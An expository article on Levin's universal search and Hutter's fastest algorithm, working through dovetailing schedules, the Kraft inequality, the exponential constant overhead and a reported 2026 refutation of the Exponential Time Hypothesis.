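# Levin's universal search, its constant-factor overhead, and the cost of enumerating all traders in logical induction

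## Programs, running time and running all programs at once

Universal search solves a problem by running every possible program on it at once, each with a fixed share of the machine's time, until one of them produces a correct answer. Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, and nobody has to know beforehand which program that is. However, the constant grows exponentially with the length of that program.

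Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and co-authors published in 2016, also works through a list, in this case of all efficient trading rules. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no rule on the list can make unlimited profit. Running it takes far too much computation to be practical, and its prices can take a very long time to become any good. Whether the slowness of universal search explains both problems depends on how running time is shared and how much the sharing slows the computation.

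### Programs as strings of bits

To run all programs, a machine first needs a list of them, and the easiest way to get one is to treat programs as data. A universal machine can run any program it receives as data; an ordinary computer with enough memory is close to one. For a fixed universal machine, a program *p* is a string of 0s and 1s, and its program length ℓ(*p*) is the number of bits in the string. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so the machine can list them all by counting upward, shortest first. Most of these strings are useless because they crash, loop forever or do something trivial, but the list includes a program for every algorithm.

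The length of a program depends on the machine it runs on. Machine B can run a program written for machine A if an interpreter for A is put in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. So the length of the shortest program for a given output differs by at most an additive constant between universal machines. Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that this result is often regarded as the birth of the field. The constant is mostly harmless for measuring information, but it matters more here because the overhead of universal search grows exponentially with program length. A 1,000-bit interpreter can multiply the running time by a constant factor of 2^1000.

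### What a constant factor hides

The running time of a program is the number of elementary steps it takes before it halts. Theorists mostly care how this number grows with the size *n* of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than *n*^*k* for some fixed *k*. At *n* = 100, a program that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. Because of this gap, people often treat "polynomial" as a synonym for "fast".

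Two running times are the same up to a constant factor if each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. The multiple can be 2 or 2^100, as long as it does not depend on the input. Ignoring constant factors lets people compare algorithms without specifying the hardware, and it is sensible when the factors are small, since a faster computer can make up for them. When the factors are large, it can mislead badly. A program that takes 2^100 · *n*² steps runs in polynomial time, and for inputs of size 114 or more it is faster than a program that takes 2^*n* steps. But at size 114 both take more than 10^34 steps, and even on an input of size 1 the polynomial program would take some 40 trillion years on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

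Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, writes that the notion of an optimal algorithm for search problems "ignores constant factors **completely**". Theory offers little to replace it. Levin poses the open question of whether any algorithm for a complete search problem (one to which all the others reduce) is so good that no other algorithm is ten times faster on any infinite set of inputs. Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) argues for universal search but also notes that the constant, though independent of the size of the problem, may be huge.

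### Two programs on one machine

Dovetailing means running several programs on one machine by switching between them, so that each gets unlimited time in the long run. Hutter introduces it with two algorithms, A and B, that solve the same problem, such as a depth-first and a breadth-first search of the same game tree. Which is faster may depend on the tree, and nobody can tell in advance. Dovetailing alternates between one step of A and one step of B, and stops as soon as either halts with the answer. If A needs 1,000 steps and B needs a million, the combined run finishes after about 2,000 steps. On every input, the combined run takes at most twice the time of the faster program, even if the slower one would never halt.

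The slowdown factor is the number by which a program's running time is multiplied when it shares the machine. Here it is 2 for both programs, but the machine need not split its time evenly. If A gets nine steps in every ten and B gets the remaining one, A's slowdown factor is 10/9 and B's is 10. In general, a program that gets a share *w* of the time and needs *t* steps finishes after about *t*/*w* steps of the whole, so its slowdown factor is 1/*w*. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a larger share for one program leaves less for the others, and choosing a schedule amounts to guessing which program will turn out to be good.

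This arithmetic assumes that switching between programs takes no time. On a Turing machine, the textbook model with a tape and a moving head, switching may take time. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) points out that the head may have to travel back and forth across long stretches of tape to reach each program's stored state, which can take too much time. Universal search therefore runs each program in long blocks of steps instead of one step at a time.

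### Infinitely many programs

A machine can run two programs by alternating steps between them. With infinitely many programs, plain round-robin fails because the machine does one step of program 1, one step of program 2, one of program 3, and so on, and never gets back to program 1. Running each program to its end before starting the next also fails because the first one that loops forever blocks all the rest, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify the programs that loop.

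A simple repair is to add one program to the circle each round. In round 1 the machine runs one step of program 1, in round 2 one step each of programs 1 and 2, in round 3 one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every program now gets as many steps as it needs, but its share of the machine's steps shrinks because each round is longer than the last. Program 1 does its thousandth step only after about half a million steps in all, and its millionth after about 500 billion. A running time of *t* becomes roughly *t*²/2, so the slowdown gets worse the longer the program runs. To keep the slowdown constant, the machine must give each program a share that never shrinks.

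Those shares cannot all be equal, and because there are infinitely many programs, their slowdown factors have no upper limit. If every factor were at most 100, for example, then 101 programs would each have done *t* steps after only 100*t* steps of the machine, which is impossible.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes Li and Vitányi's schedule SIMPLE, which gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, program 3 every second step of what then remains, and so on. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which add up to 1, and program *k* has a slowdown factor of 2^*k*. This factor is constant for each program, but it can be very large. If every bit string counts as a program and the list runs from short to long, a program's position is exponential in its length, so its slowdown factor is doubly exponential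 in its length. For example, more than a million strings come before the first one of 20 bits, so its slowdown factor is about 2 to the power of a million.

It would be much better to base the share on length directly and give each program 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) of the time. A 20-bit program would then have a slowdown factor of 2^20, about a million. But if all bit strings are programs, these shares add up to more than the total time. The two one-bit strings get half each, which uses all of it. The four two-bit strings would also use all of it, at a quarter each, and so would the strings of every other length.

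We can fix this by allowing fewer strings as programs. In a prefix-free code, no program is the beginning of another, so if 110 is a program, then 1101 and 11000 are not. The shares 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) then always add up to at most 1, which is known as the Kraft inequality. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down a 0 or a 1 each time, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular program *p* is 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). Since no program is the beginning of another, the sequence can begin with at most one of them. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their chances add up to at most 1.

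Four programs are enough to show the schedule at work. Write them as 0, 10, 110 and 111.

| Program | Length | Share of the time | Its turns in every eight steps | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 8 |

The shares of the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so every step is assigned to exactly one program. If 110 solves the problem in 100 steps and the other three loop forever, the machine has its answer within 800 steps. If the same four programs were written as 0, 1, 00 and 01, the code would not be prefix-free, since 0 is the beginning of both 00 and 01. The shares would add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, so the machine would have to fit twelve steps into every eight.

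Requiring a prefix-free code need not make programs much longer. The simplest way to make one is to write a 1 before every bit of the program, meaning that another bit follows, and a 0 at the end. This turns ℓ bits into 2ℓ + 1, which roughly squares the slowdown factor. Encoding only the program's length this way, then writing the program unchanged, adds far fewer bits. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so a 1,000-bit program needs a 21-bit header, for a total of 1,021 bits. Some machines make the code unnecessary. The one Hutter uses reads its input from left to right without going back, and the program is by definition whatever it has read when it halts. If it halts after reading 110, it never reads a fourth bit, so 1101 cannot be a program for it.

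Conversely, every list of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality has a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths. So any way of dividing up the time amounts to a choice of code, in which programs with larger shares get shorter codewords. The match is only up to a factor of 2 in each share, because lengths are whole numbers.

### Checking the answers

In the example with A and B, both algorithms were correct, so the machine could accept the output of whichever halted first. Among all programs, the first to halt is almost certainly a tiny one that prints nonsense. Universal search therefore needs a verifier, a fast procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Each time a program halts, the verifier checks its output, and if the output is wrong, the machine discards it and continues. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a bound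 for universal search of about 2^ℓ(*p*) times the running time of the best program *p*, where that running time includes the time to verify *p*'s answer.

Many problems come with a verifier, a procedure for checking proposed solutions. A proposed factorisation of a large number, for example, can be checked by multiplying the factors. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does quickly. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

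Other problems have no such check. It is easy to add up the distances on a route through 50 cities, but much harder to be sure that no shorter route exists. A search can still keep the best route found before a time limit runs out, and Hutter notes that universal search extends to time-limited optimisation in this way. For many tasks even that fails, because there is no way to tell which of two wrong answers is better. An extreme case is assigning a probability to an unproved mathematical statement. If one program gives 0.3 and another gives 0.6, nothing available today shows which is better, and a proof next year will show only whether the statement was true. So logical induction cannot run its trading rules until one succeeds and then stop. It has to keep them all and combine them, which suggests that its running time may have a different source from that of universal search.

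The best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, also concerns the difference between finding and checking solutions. P is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which some program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP is the larger class, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3, 2026, that the question was still open. About ten days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had released AI-written proofs that settle an algebraic counterpart of it. Even an answer might change less than people expect, because, as Fortnow notes, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone ever to run. Universal search is hard to use for the same reason.

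## Levin's universal search

Levin's universal search gives every program a fixed share of the machine's time, set by a prefix-free code, and uses a verifier to recognise a correct answer. Levin published it in 1973 in a single sentence near the end of a two-page paper that was mainly about another topic.

### A theorem without a proof

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* is about problems that people could solve only by trying every possibility, such as finding a proof of limited length. Levin defines a search problem as finding, for a given string *x*, a string *y* such that the pair (*x*, *y*) has some property *A*. The lengths of *x* and *y* must be polynomially related, and some algorithm, the verifier, must be able to check *A* in time polynomial in the length of *x*.

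Most of the paper concerns six such problems. Levin called them universal because every other search problem reduces to each of them, meaning that we can quickly turn any instance of the other problem into an equivalent instance of this one. Complexity theorists now call such problems NP-complete. The word "universal" in the title therefore describes the problems, and the algorithm later named universal search appears only in Theorem 2. According to this theorem, for every search problem there is one algorithm that takes at most a fixed multiple of any other algorithm's running time, plus a term polynomial in the length of *x*. Levin gave no proof or hint of one, and wrote only that the theorem holds "in the system of Kolmogorov-Uspensky algorithms".

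Levin recounted this history half a century later. While studying Andrei Kolmogorov's ideas about information, he noticed that similar constructions gave an optimal algorithm for a tiling problem, and therefore for every search problem, since all of them reduce to tiling. Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract and was much more interested in the reductions, which he thought Levin should publish. Levin spent years trying to reduce tiling to some popular problem before publishing. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could. He submitted several papers in 1972, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search in one of them.

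Few people noticed the theorem. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), Boris Trakhtenbrot, the historian of Soviet complexity theory, thought readers had missed it in the excitement over the rest of the paper. *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues* says it stayed virtually unknown partly because the proof was missing.

### Why the machine matters

Levin named a particular kind of machine because universal search spends nearly all its time simulating other programs. If simulating *t* steps takes 10*t* steps, the overhead is a factor of 10, which is harmless in a theorem that ignores constant factors. But when a Turing machine with a fixed number of tapes simulates one with more tapes, the best known method takes *t* · log *t* steps. The overhead then grows with the running time, and the search is no longer optimal up to a constant factor.

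A Kolmogorov-Uspensky machine avoids the problem because it has no tape. Its memory is a network of linked nodes, and in each step the machine inspects and rewires only a small neighbourhood around an active node. It can therefore link a simulated program directly to the data the program is working on, whereas a Turing machine would have to move its head between them. Each simulated step takes a bounded number of real steps, and the bound may depend on the program but not on how long it runs.

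Kolmogorov had wanted such a machine for a different reason. In the 1950s the mathematician Sergey Yablonsky claimed to have shown that a certain problem required exhaustive search. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov saw no basis for this claim, since the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Valid proofs needed a convincing definition of running time, and Turing machines seemed too restricted to provide one.

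The definition of time also has to exclude spurious speed-ups. A Turing machine with a larger alphabet can pack several symbols into one and do several of the original machine's steps in one. Hutter avoids this problem in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* by measuring every program, including the universal one, on the same universal machine.

### The search in phases

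Since Levin published no schedule, people use later versions. The standard one, which Li and Vitányi call SEARCH, works in phases:

1. Start with phase *i* = 1.
2. In phase *i*, take every program *p* with ℓ(*p*) at most *i* and run it on the input *x*, from the beginning, for 2^(*i*−ℓ(*p*)) steps. If it halts with some output, use what remains of these steps to run the verifier on that output.
3. If the verifier accepts, print the output and stop. Otherwise go on to phase *i* + 1.

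For the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the phases look like this:

| Phase | Steps for 0 | Steps for 10 | Steps for 110 | Steps for 111 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | none | none | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

Suppose again that 110 solves the problem in 100 steps, now including the check, and that the others loop forever. In phase 9 it gets 64 steps, which is too few. In phase 10 it gets 128 and succeeds. If the machine runs the programs in the order of the table, the whole search takes 1,888 steps. Fine-grained dovetailing needed at most 800, because it never threw any work away. Here 110 restarts in every phase, which wastes the 127 steps it ran in phases 3 to 9.

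Restarting programs in each phase wastes time but simplifies the search. The machine doesn't have to store the memory of every unfinished program, and it switches between programs far less often. Each phase is about twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier phases together take no longer than the last one, and restarting increases the running time by at most a factor of 2.

### Deriving the bound

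To work out how long universal search takes, let *p* be any program that solves the problem on input *x*, and let *t* be its running time on *x*, including the time to check its answer.

In phase *i*, each program *p* runs for at most 2^(*i*−ℓ(*p*)) steps. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs is at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps. Phases 1 through *k* therefore take at most 2 + 4 + ... + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 2 steps in total.

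Program *p* succeeds in the first phase *k* that gives it at least *t* steps, so 2^(*k*−ℓ(*p*)) is at least *t*. Phase *k* − 1 was too short, which means that 2^(*k*−1) is less than 2^ℓ(*p*) · *t*, and so 2^*k* is less than 2 · 2^ℓ(*p*) · *t*. The total is less than twice 2^*k*. This gives

total time < 4 · 2^ℓ(*p*) · *t*.

One factor of 2 comes from restarting and the other from rounding, since a program that just misses its deadline has to wait for the next phase, which is twice as long. If some other program finds a correct answer earlier, the search ends sooner. The derivation doesn't use any knowledge of *p*, so the bound holds for every program that solves the problem on *x*, including the best one.

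A 5-bit program that needs 8 steps gets 1 step in phase 5, 2 in phase 6, 4 in phase 7 and 8 in phase 8. The search therefore ends by phase 8, after at most 2^9 − 2 = 510 steps, about twice 2^5 · 8 = 256. If the program needed 9 steps, it would not finish until phase 9, and the limit would be 1,022 steps, about three and a half times 2^5 · 9 = 288. Chedid gives a proof due to Ray Solomonoff with a factor of 2 instead of 4. The proof assumes that the running time exactly equals the program's allotment in the last phase, so it doesn't have to round the running time up to a power of 2.

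Levin's additive term comes from the checking time. The time *t* is the program's own running time plus the time for checking. The checking time is polynomial in the length of *x* and remains so when multiplied by a constant. Moving it out of *t* gives Theorem 2 in its original form.

We can also read the bound as a statement about single problem instances. Phase *i* covers every solution that some program *p* generates and checks in *t* steps, where ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t* is at most *i*. The smallest value of this sum for a given solution is its Levin complexity, written Kt. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) restates Levin's result as a bound on the search of at most a constant times 2^Kt steps. The search goes through candidates from low Kt to high rather than in order of length, because a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one. Levin points out that Kt makes sense for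 an individual task, so we can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem, while standard complexity theory only addresses the difficulty of proving theorems in general.

### What each bit costs

Each extra bit of program length doubles the bound. Suppose the best program needs a million steps and the machine does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

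| Length of the best program | Bound in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 4 × 10^12 | 4 microseconds |
| 40 bits | 4 × 10^18 | 4 seconds |
| 60 bits | 5 × 10^24 | 53 days |
| 80 bits | 5 × 10^30 | 150,000 years |

Eighty bits is only ten characters of ordinary text, but a program of that length can do interesting things if the programming language is compact. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and its centre column looks random. Silva found a 74.5-bit program that produces the column's first 500 values (the length is fractional because the code can use part of a bit to encode a choice). If this program took a million steps, the bound for universal search in the same language would be about 3,400 years on the same supercomputer. Most programs that people write are thousands or millions of bits long.

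A faster computer helps very little, because a machine a thousand times faster can reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. Shortening the program helps much more, either by choosing a language that suits the task or, as some later methods do, by learning from earlier problems which programs to try first.

### SIMPLE and SEARCH

Li and Vitányi compare SEARCH with their cruder schedule SIMPLE (1213121412131215...), where program *k* has a slowdown factor of 2^*k* and first runs at step 2^(*k*−1). If program *k* finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, SIMPLE needs at most 2^*k* · *t* + 2^(*k*−1) steps.

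SEARCH does much better than SIMPLE for programs far down the list. Its factor for program *k* is about 2^K(*k*), up to a constant, where K(*k*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *k*. This is because adding fixed code that generates and runs the *k*-th program to that shortest program gives a program of length K(*k*) plus a constant, which SEARCH runs like any other. Hutter gives about 2 · log *k* as an upper limit on K(*k*). For program number 1,000,000 that is about 40 bits, so the factor is at most around 10^12, leaving aside the constant. SIMPLE's factor for the same program is 2^1,000,000, which has 301,030 digits.

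In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter corrects Li and Vitányi's suggestion that SIMPLE's time also grows faster with *k* than SEARCH's. SEARCH is itself an algorithm, so SIMPLE runs it along with every other program. If SEARCH is program number *s* in SIMPLE's list, then SIMPLE is at most about 2^*s* times slower than SEARCH, and this factor is the same for all inputs and all *k*. SIMPLE's slowdown relative to program 1,000,000 is therefore less than 2^1,000,000 if 2^*s* times SEARCH's factor for that program is smaller.

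However, *s* may be enormous. If SEARCH takes 1,000 bits to write and the list contains all bit strings in order of length, then *s* is around 2^1000, and 2^*s* is far larger than the number it was supposed to replace. Hutter therefore recommends SEARCH in practice. But the argument works for any two schedules that give every program a fixed share, because each runs the other as one of its programs. Both are optimal up to a constant factor, so this kind of optimality gives no reason to prefer the more sensible schedule.

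### When there is no solution

Universal search stops only when the verifier accepts an answer, so it runs forever if the problem has no solution. Stopping it early isn't safe, because a later phase might still find a solution. This is why Hutter, following Li and Vitányi, excludes the decision version of satisfiability, which asks only whether a solution exists. Some program in the list may print "no solution" quickly and always be right, but another prints it every time and is often wrong. The verifier can't distinguish them because it only checks solutions.

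When the number of possible answers is finite, we can make the search halt by alternating its steps with those of an exhaustive search. This slows the search by a factor of 2. When there is no solution, however, we must wait for the exhaustive search to finish, so the combined search loses its optimality in exactly those cases.

The limit matters for P versus NP. If P equals NP, some program finds solutions to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time whenever they exist. Universal search then also finds them in polynomial time, and we could run it today without knowing that program. But we would not know which polynomial bounds its running time, so however long it ran without finding a solution, we could not conclude that none existed.

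### Why Blum's theorem does not forbid it

The existence of an optimal algorithm may seem surprising, because the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some problems have none. His speed-up theorem implies, for example, that there is a computable function such that for every program that computes it in *t* steps, another program computes it in at most log *t* steps on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Hutter notes that the programs in such a sequence get longer and longer and that no algorithm can generate the sequence.

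A search problem with a fast verifier cannot behave like this if we count the time for checking. Suppose one did. Universal search solves the problem, so there would be a program *q* that, on almost all inputs, needs only log *t* steps where universal search needs *t*. But by the bound above, *t* is less than 4 · 2^ℓ(*q*) · log *t*, which is impossible for large *t* because 4 · 2^ℓ(*q*) is a constant.

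The difference lies in the verifier. To check a value of Blum's function, we would have to pick a program that computes the function and run it, and for every such program there is another that is far faster. A universal search with this verifier would run no faster than the program we picked.

Speed-ups by a constant factor are possible, but they require longer programs. If a program is a million times faster than universal search on even a single input, then 4 · 2^ℓ(*p*) is more than a million, so the program has at least 18 bits. Each further factor of 10 adds about 3.3 bits to the minimum length. An endless sequence of programs, each ten times faster than the last, is therefore consistent with Levin's theorem if the programs lengthen at least that fast. Whether such sequences exist for NP-complete problems is essentially the question Levin left open.

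### 3-SAT and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", each with three variables or their negations. A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula, while trying all assignments of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

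The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(*n*), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times 2^(*c* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)), where *c* is a constant.

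In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The formula "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or *c*)" has five solutions. The algorithm replaces the *b* in the second clause with a blend, (1 − *T*) · *b* + *T* · *c*, where *T* is a number we can choose. The number of solutions then becomes 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. At *T* = 1 the second clause mentions only *c*, so the formula splits into two independent parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the count is 3 · 1 = 3. We can use this value and the slope of the line to recover the true count of 5 at *T* = 0. The real algorithm does the same with high-degree curves and formulas that are much harder to split.

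Both new algorithms count solutions, but we can easily turn a counter into a program that finds one. The program sets the first variable to true and counts the solutions that remain. If there are none, it sets the variable to false. It then repeats this for each remaining variable. This takes about *n* counts, so the time is still 2^o(*n*). If the program has length ℓ, universal search needs less than 4 · 2^ℓ · 2^o(*n*) steps on every satisfiable formula. Since 2^ℓ does not depend on *n*, this is also 2^o(*n*). Universal search has run this program, along with every other, since 1973, so it already had this running time when most people in the field believed that no algorithm did.

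It would even have been enough to find a separate algorithm for each exponent, one that takes 2^(0.1*n*) steps, another that takes 2^(0.01*n*), and so on. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) credits Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum with distinguishing such a family from a single algorithm whose exponent is sublinear. For satisfiable formulas, universal search is such a single algorithm. Its running time is within a constant factor of each algorithm in the family, so as *n* grows its exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. *On Optimal Inverters* also describes Levin's argument as a way to combine a family of algorithms into one, at least for instances that have a solution.

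The result matters less for other problems. Fortnow notes that the algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^*n* steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Universal search gets no new bound for that problem either. On unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, the new algorithms report a count of zero, while universal search keeps running.

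### Two very large constants

None of this makes 3-SAT easier in practice, partly because of the factor 4 · 2^ℓ. If the program took 10,000 bits, the factor would have more than 3,000 digits, and for a formula with fewer than 10,000 variables, trying all assignments would take less time than the bound allows. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation on November 28. If a simpler algorithm also has a shorter program, the bound for universal search improves without any change to the search itself.

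The other reason, unrelated to universal search, is that the constants in the exponents of the new algorithms are so large that the algorithms only help on impractically large inputs. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's algorithm, after several improvements, beats the best known ones on general 3-SAT only from about 2^(8.6 · 10^9) variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which works backwards from failed guesses and records what caused them. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat it.

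At these sizes the overhead of universal search is negligible. It adds ℓ + 2, here 10,002, to the exponent, while the number of variables has more than two billion digits. Universal search is therefore nearly as good as the new algorithms on formulas large enough for them to win, but no one could write down such a formula. On formulas that people actually want to solve, the factor 2^ℓ alone makes universal search useless, whatever the best program is.

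### Goldreich's reply

It is fair to complain that the constant makes the algorithm useless. But Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist, calls the overhead "a secondary consideration" in his comments on Trevisan's *The program-enumeration bottleneck in average-case complexity theory*, a paper about this theorem and two others by Levin with the same kind of overhead. He calls it secondary because people think of it only after they have understood the proof. Before that, they would probably think the theorem was plainly wrong, or at least very hard to prove. He writes that clever researchers forget this once they have seen how simple the proof is, and tell themselves that they learned nothing.

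Despite years of work, nobody knows how fast the best possible method for factoring large numbers is. Yet SEARCH, with multiplication as its verifier, matches that method up to a constant factor. The program takes less than a page, and writing it requires no knowledge of factoring beyond how to multiply. Before Levin, one could reasonably have doubted that a best algorithm, in this sense, existed. His result is a discovery about search problems regardless of the size of the constant, but that size makes the theorem no help to anyone who has a number to factor.

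Levin isn't convinced that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some quite efficient and quite universal way of guessing built in. Every bit the universal machine wastes doubles the time, so its language would have to be extremely economical. Levin suspects that brains have such a language, since people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he admits that "this is just a feeling". Goldreich had always felt that the overhead of enumeration was unavoidable, and Trevisan argues in support that no universal search can have a slowdown that is only polynomial in the length of the program unless P equals NP.

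## Hutter's algorithm, which moves the cost into an added constant

Universal search needs a verifier, and its slowdown factor multiplies the running time on every input. In 2002 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that needs no verifier and is only about five times slower than the best program once inputs are large enough. The exponential overhead remains, but as a fixed number of steps added to the running time.

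### Searching for proofs

Hutter's algorithm starts from a program *g* that solves the problem, however slowly, or from a formal specification of what a solution is. It searches for a formal proof that some program *p* gives the same output as *g* on every input. Once it finds a proof, it can use *p*'s answers without checking them, unlike universal search, which checks individual answers.

A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A machine can check a proof, and it can list all proofs the same way it lists all programs.

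Since a correct program may be even slower than *g*, the proof must also establish a time bound. This is another program, t_p, that computes an upper limit t_p(*x*) on the running time of *p* on any input *x*. For the schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns, t_p could read *n* from the input and print 2*n*³, which takes far less time than multiplying the matrices.

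Three processes run side by side:

- A gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all proofs. When a proof establishes that some *p* computes the same function as *g* and never takes longer than t_p, A adds the pair (*p*, t_p) to a list.
- B gets 10 per cent and dovetails over the time bounds on the list, giving each pair a share of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)−ℓ(t_p)). When a bound for the input *x* turns out lower than the lowest so far, B makes its program the current best.
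- C gets 80 per cent. It runs the current best program for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is best by then for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. When a program halts, C prints its output and stops everything. Until B finds something better, the current best program is *g*.

Unlike universal search, Hutter's algorithm can compare programs before running them, so it splits time only among the computations of their time bounds, which are usually fast.

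### The timing argument

The theorem in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* covers every program *p* that provably computes the same function as *g* and has a provable time bound t_p. On every input *x*,

total time ≤ 5 · t_p(*x*) + d_p · time_tp(*x*) + c_p,

where time_tp(*x*) is the time it takes to compute the bound. The constants d_p and c_p depend on *p* but not on *x*. Nobody needs to know *p*, t_p or the proof in advance.

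To derive this, take one such pair and let ℓ(proof) be the length of its shortest proof. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ(proof)+1) proofs of at most this length. Checking one takes O(ℓ(proof)²) steps, meaning at most some fixed multiple of ℓ(proof)², because the machine has to compare each formula with the axioms and the earlier formulas. A has a tenth of the time, so the pair is on the list by time

T_A ≤ 10 · 2^(ℓ(proof)+1) · O(ℓ(proof)²).

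B then has to compute t_p(*x*). It also has a tenth of the time, and it gives this pair a share of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)−ℓ(t_p)), so it finishes by time

T_B ≤ T_A + 10 · 2^(ℓ(*p*)+ℓ(t_p)) · time_tp(*x*).

If C hasn't stopped with an answer by time T_B, it is in the middle of a run of some length *k*. The earlier runs took *k* − 1 steps in total and C gets 80 per cent of the time, so *k* is at most 0.8 · T_B. If the current run succeeds, C has done fewer than 2*k* steps, and the total time is at most 2 · T_B. Otherwise C starts a run of 2*k* steps with a program whose bound is no higher than t_p(*x*). If 2*k* steps are enough for that bound, C finishes within 4*k* steps, or a total time of 4 · T_B.

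If 2*k* steps are not enough, C keeps doubling the number of steps until a run is longer than the bound. That run is at most 2 · t_p(*x*) steps long, because the one before it was no longer than the bound. All the runs together take at most 4 · t_p(*x*) steps, and since C does four steps in every five, the total time is at most 5 · t_p(*x*).

So the total never exceeds 4 · T_B + 5 · t_p(*x*). Inserting T_B gives the constants:

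d_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(*p*)+ℓ(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(proof)+1) · O(ℓ(proof)²).

For example, suppose B finds a bound of 100 steps while C is in its 16-step run. C fails with 16, 32 and 64 steps and succeeds in the 128-step run. If the program needs all 100 steps, C has done 127 steps in its earlier runs and 100 in the last, or 227 in total. The whole machine has then done about 284, which is under the theorem's limit of 500.

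Giving C more of the time lowers the factor from 5 towards 4. With 99 per cent for C and 0.5 per cent each for A and B, the factor is about 4.04, but the 40 in both constants becomes 800. *The New AI* reports that the factor can come arbitrarily close to 1. Hutter's proof only gets it arbitrarily close to 4, and Hutter writes that he could not reduce it further.

### How large the constants are

For a 1,000-bit proof, which is about as long as 125 characters of text, 40 · 2^1001 is about 8.6 × 10^302, and the factor O(ℓ(proof)²) multiplies that by roughly a million. Even without that factor, a machine that does 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^277 years. With the factor included, and if the constant hidden in the O() is 1, the machine could get through the proofs of up to about 66 bits, or eight characters, in one year. The last line of every useful proof contains *p* and t_p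 written out in full, so c_p is normally even larger than d_p.

Hutter points out that A's work does not depend on the input. If A saves its progress and continues from there on the next input, c_p is added to the running time only once, while universal search's constant factor applies to every input.

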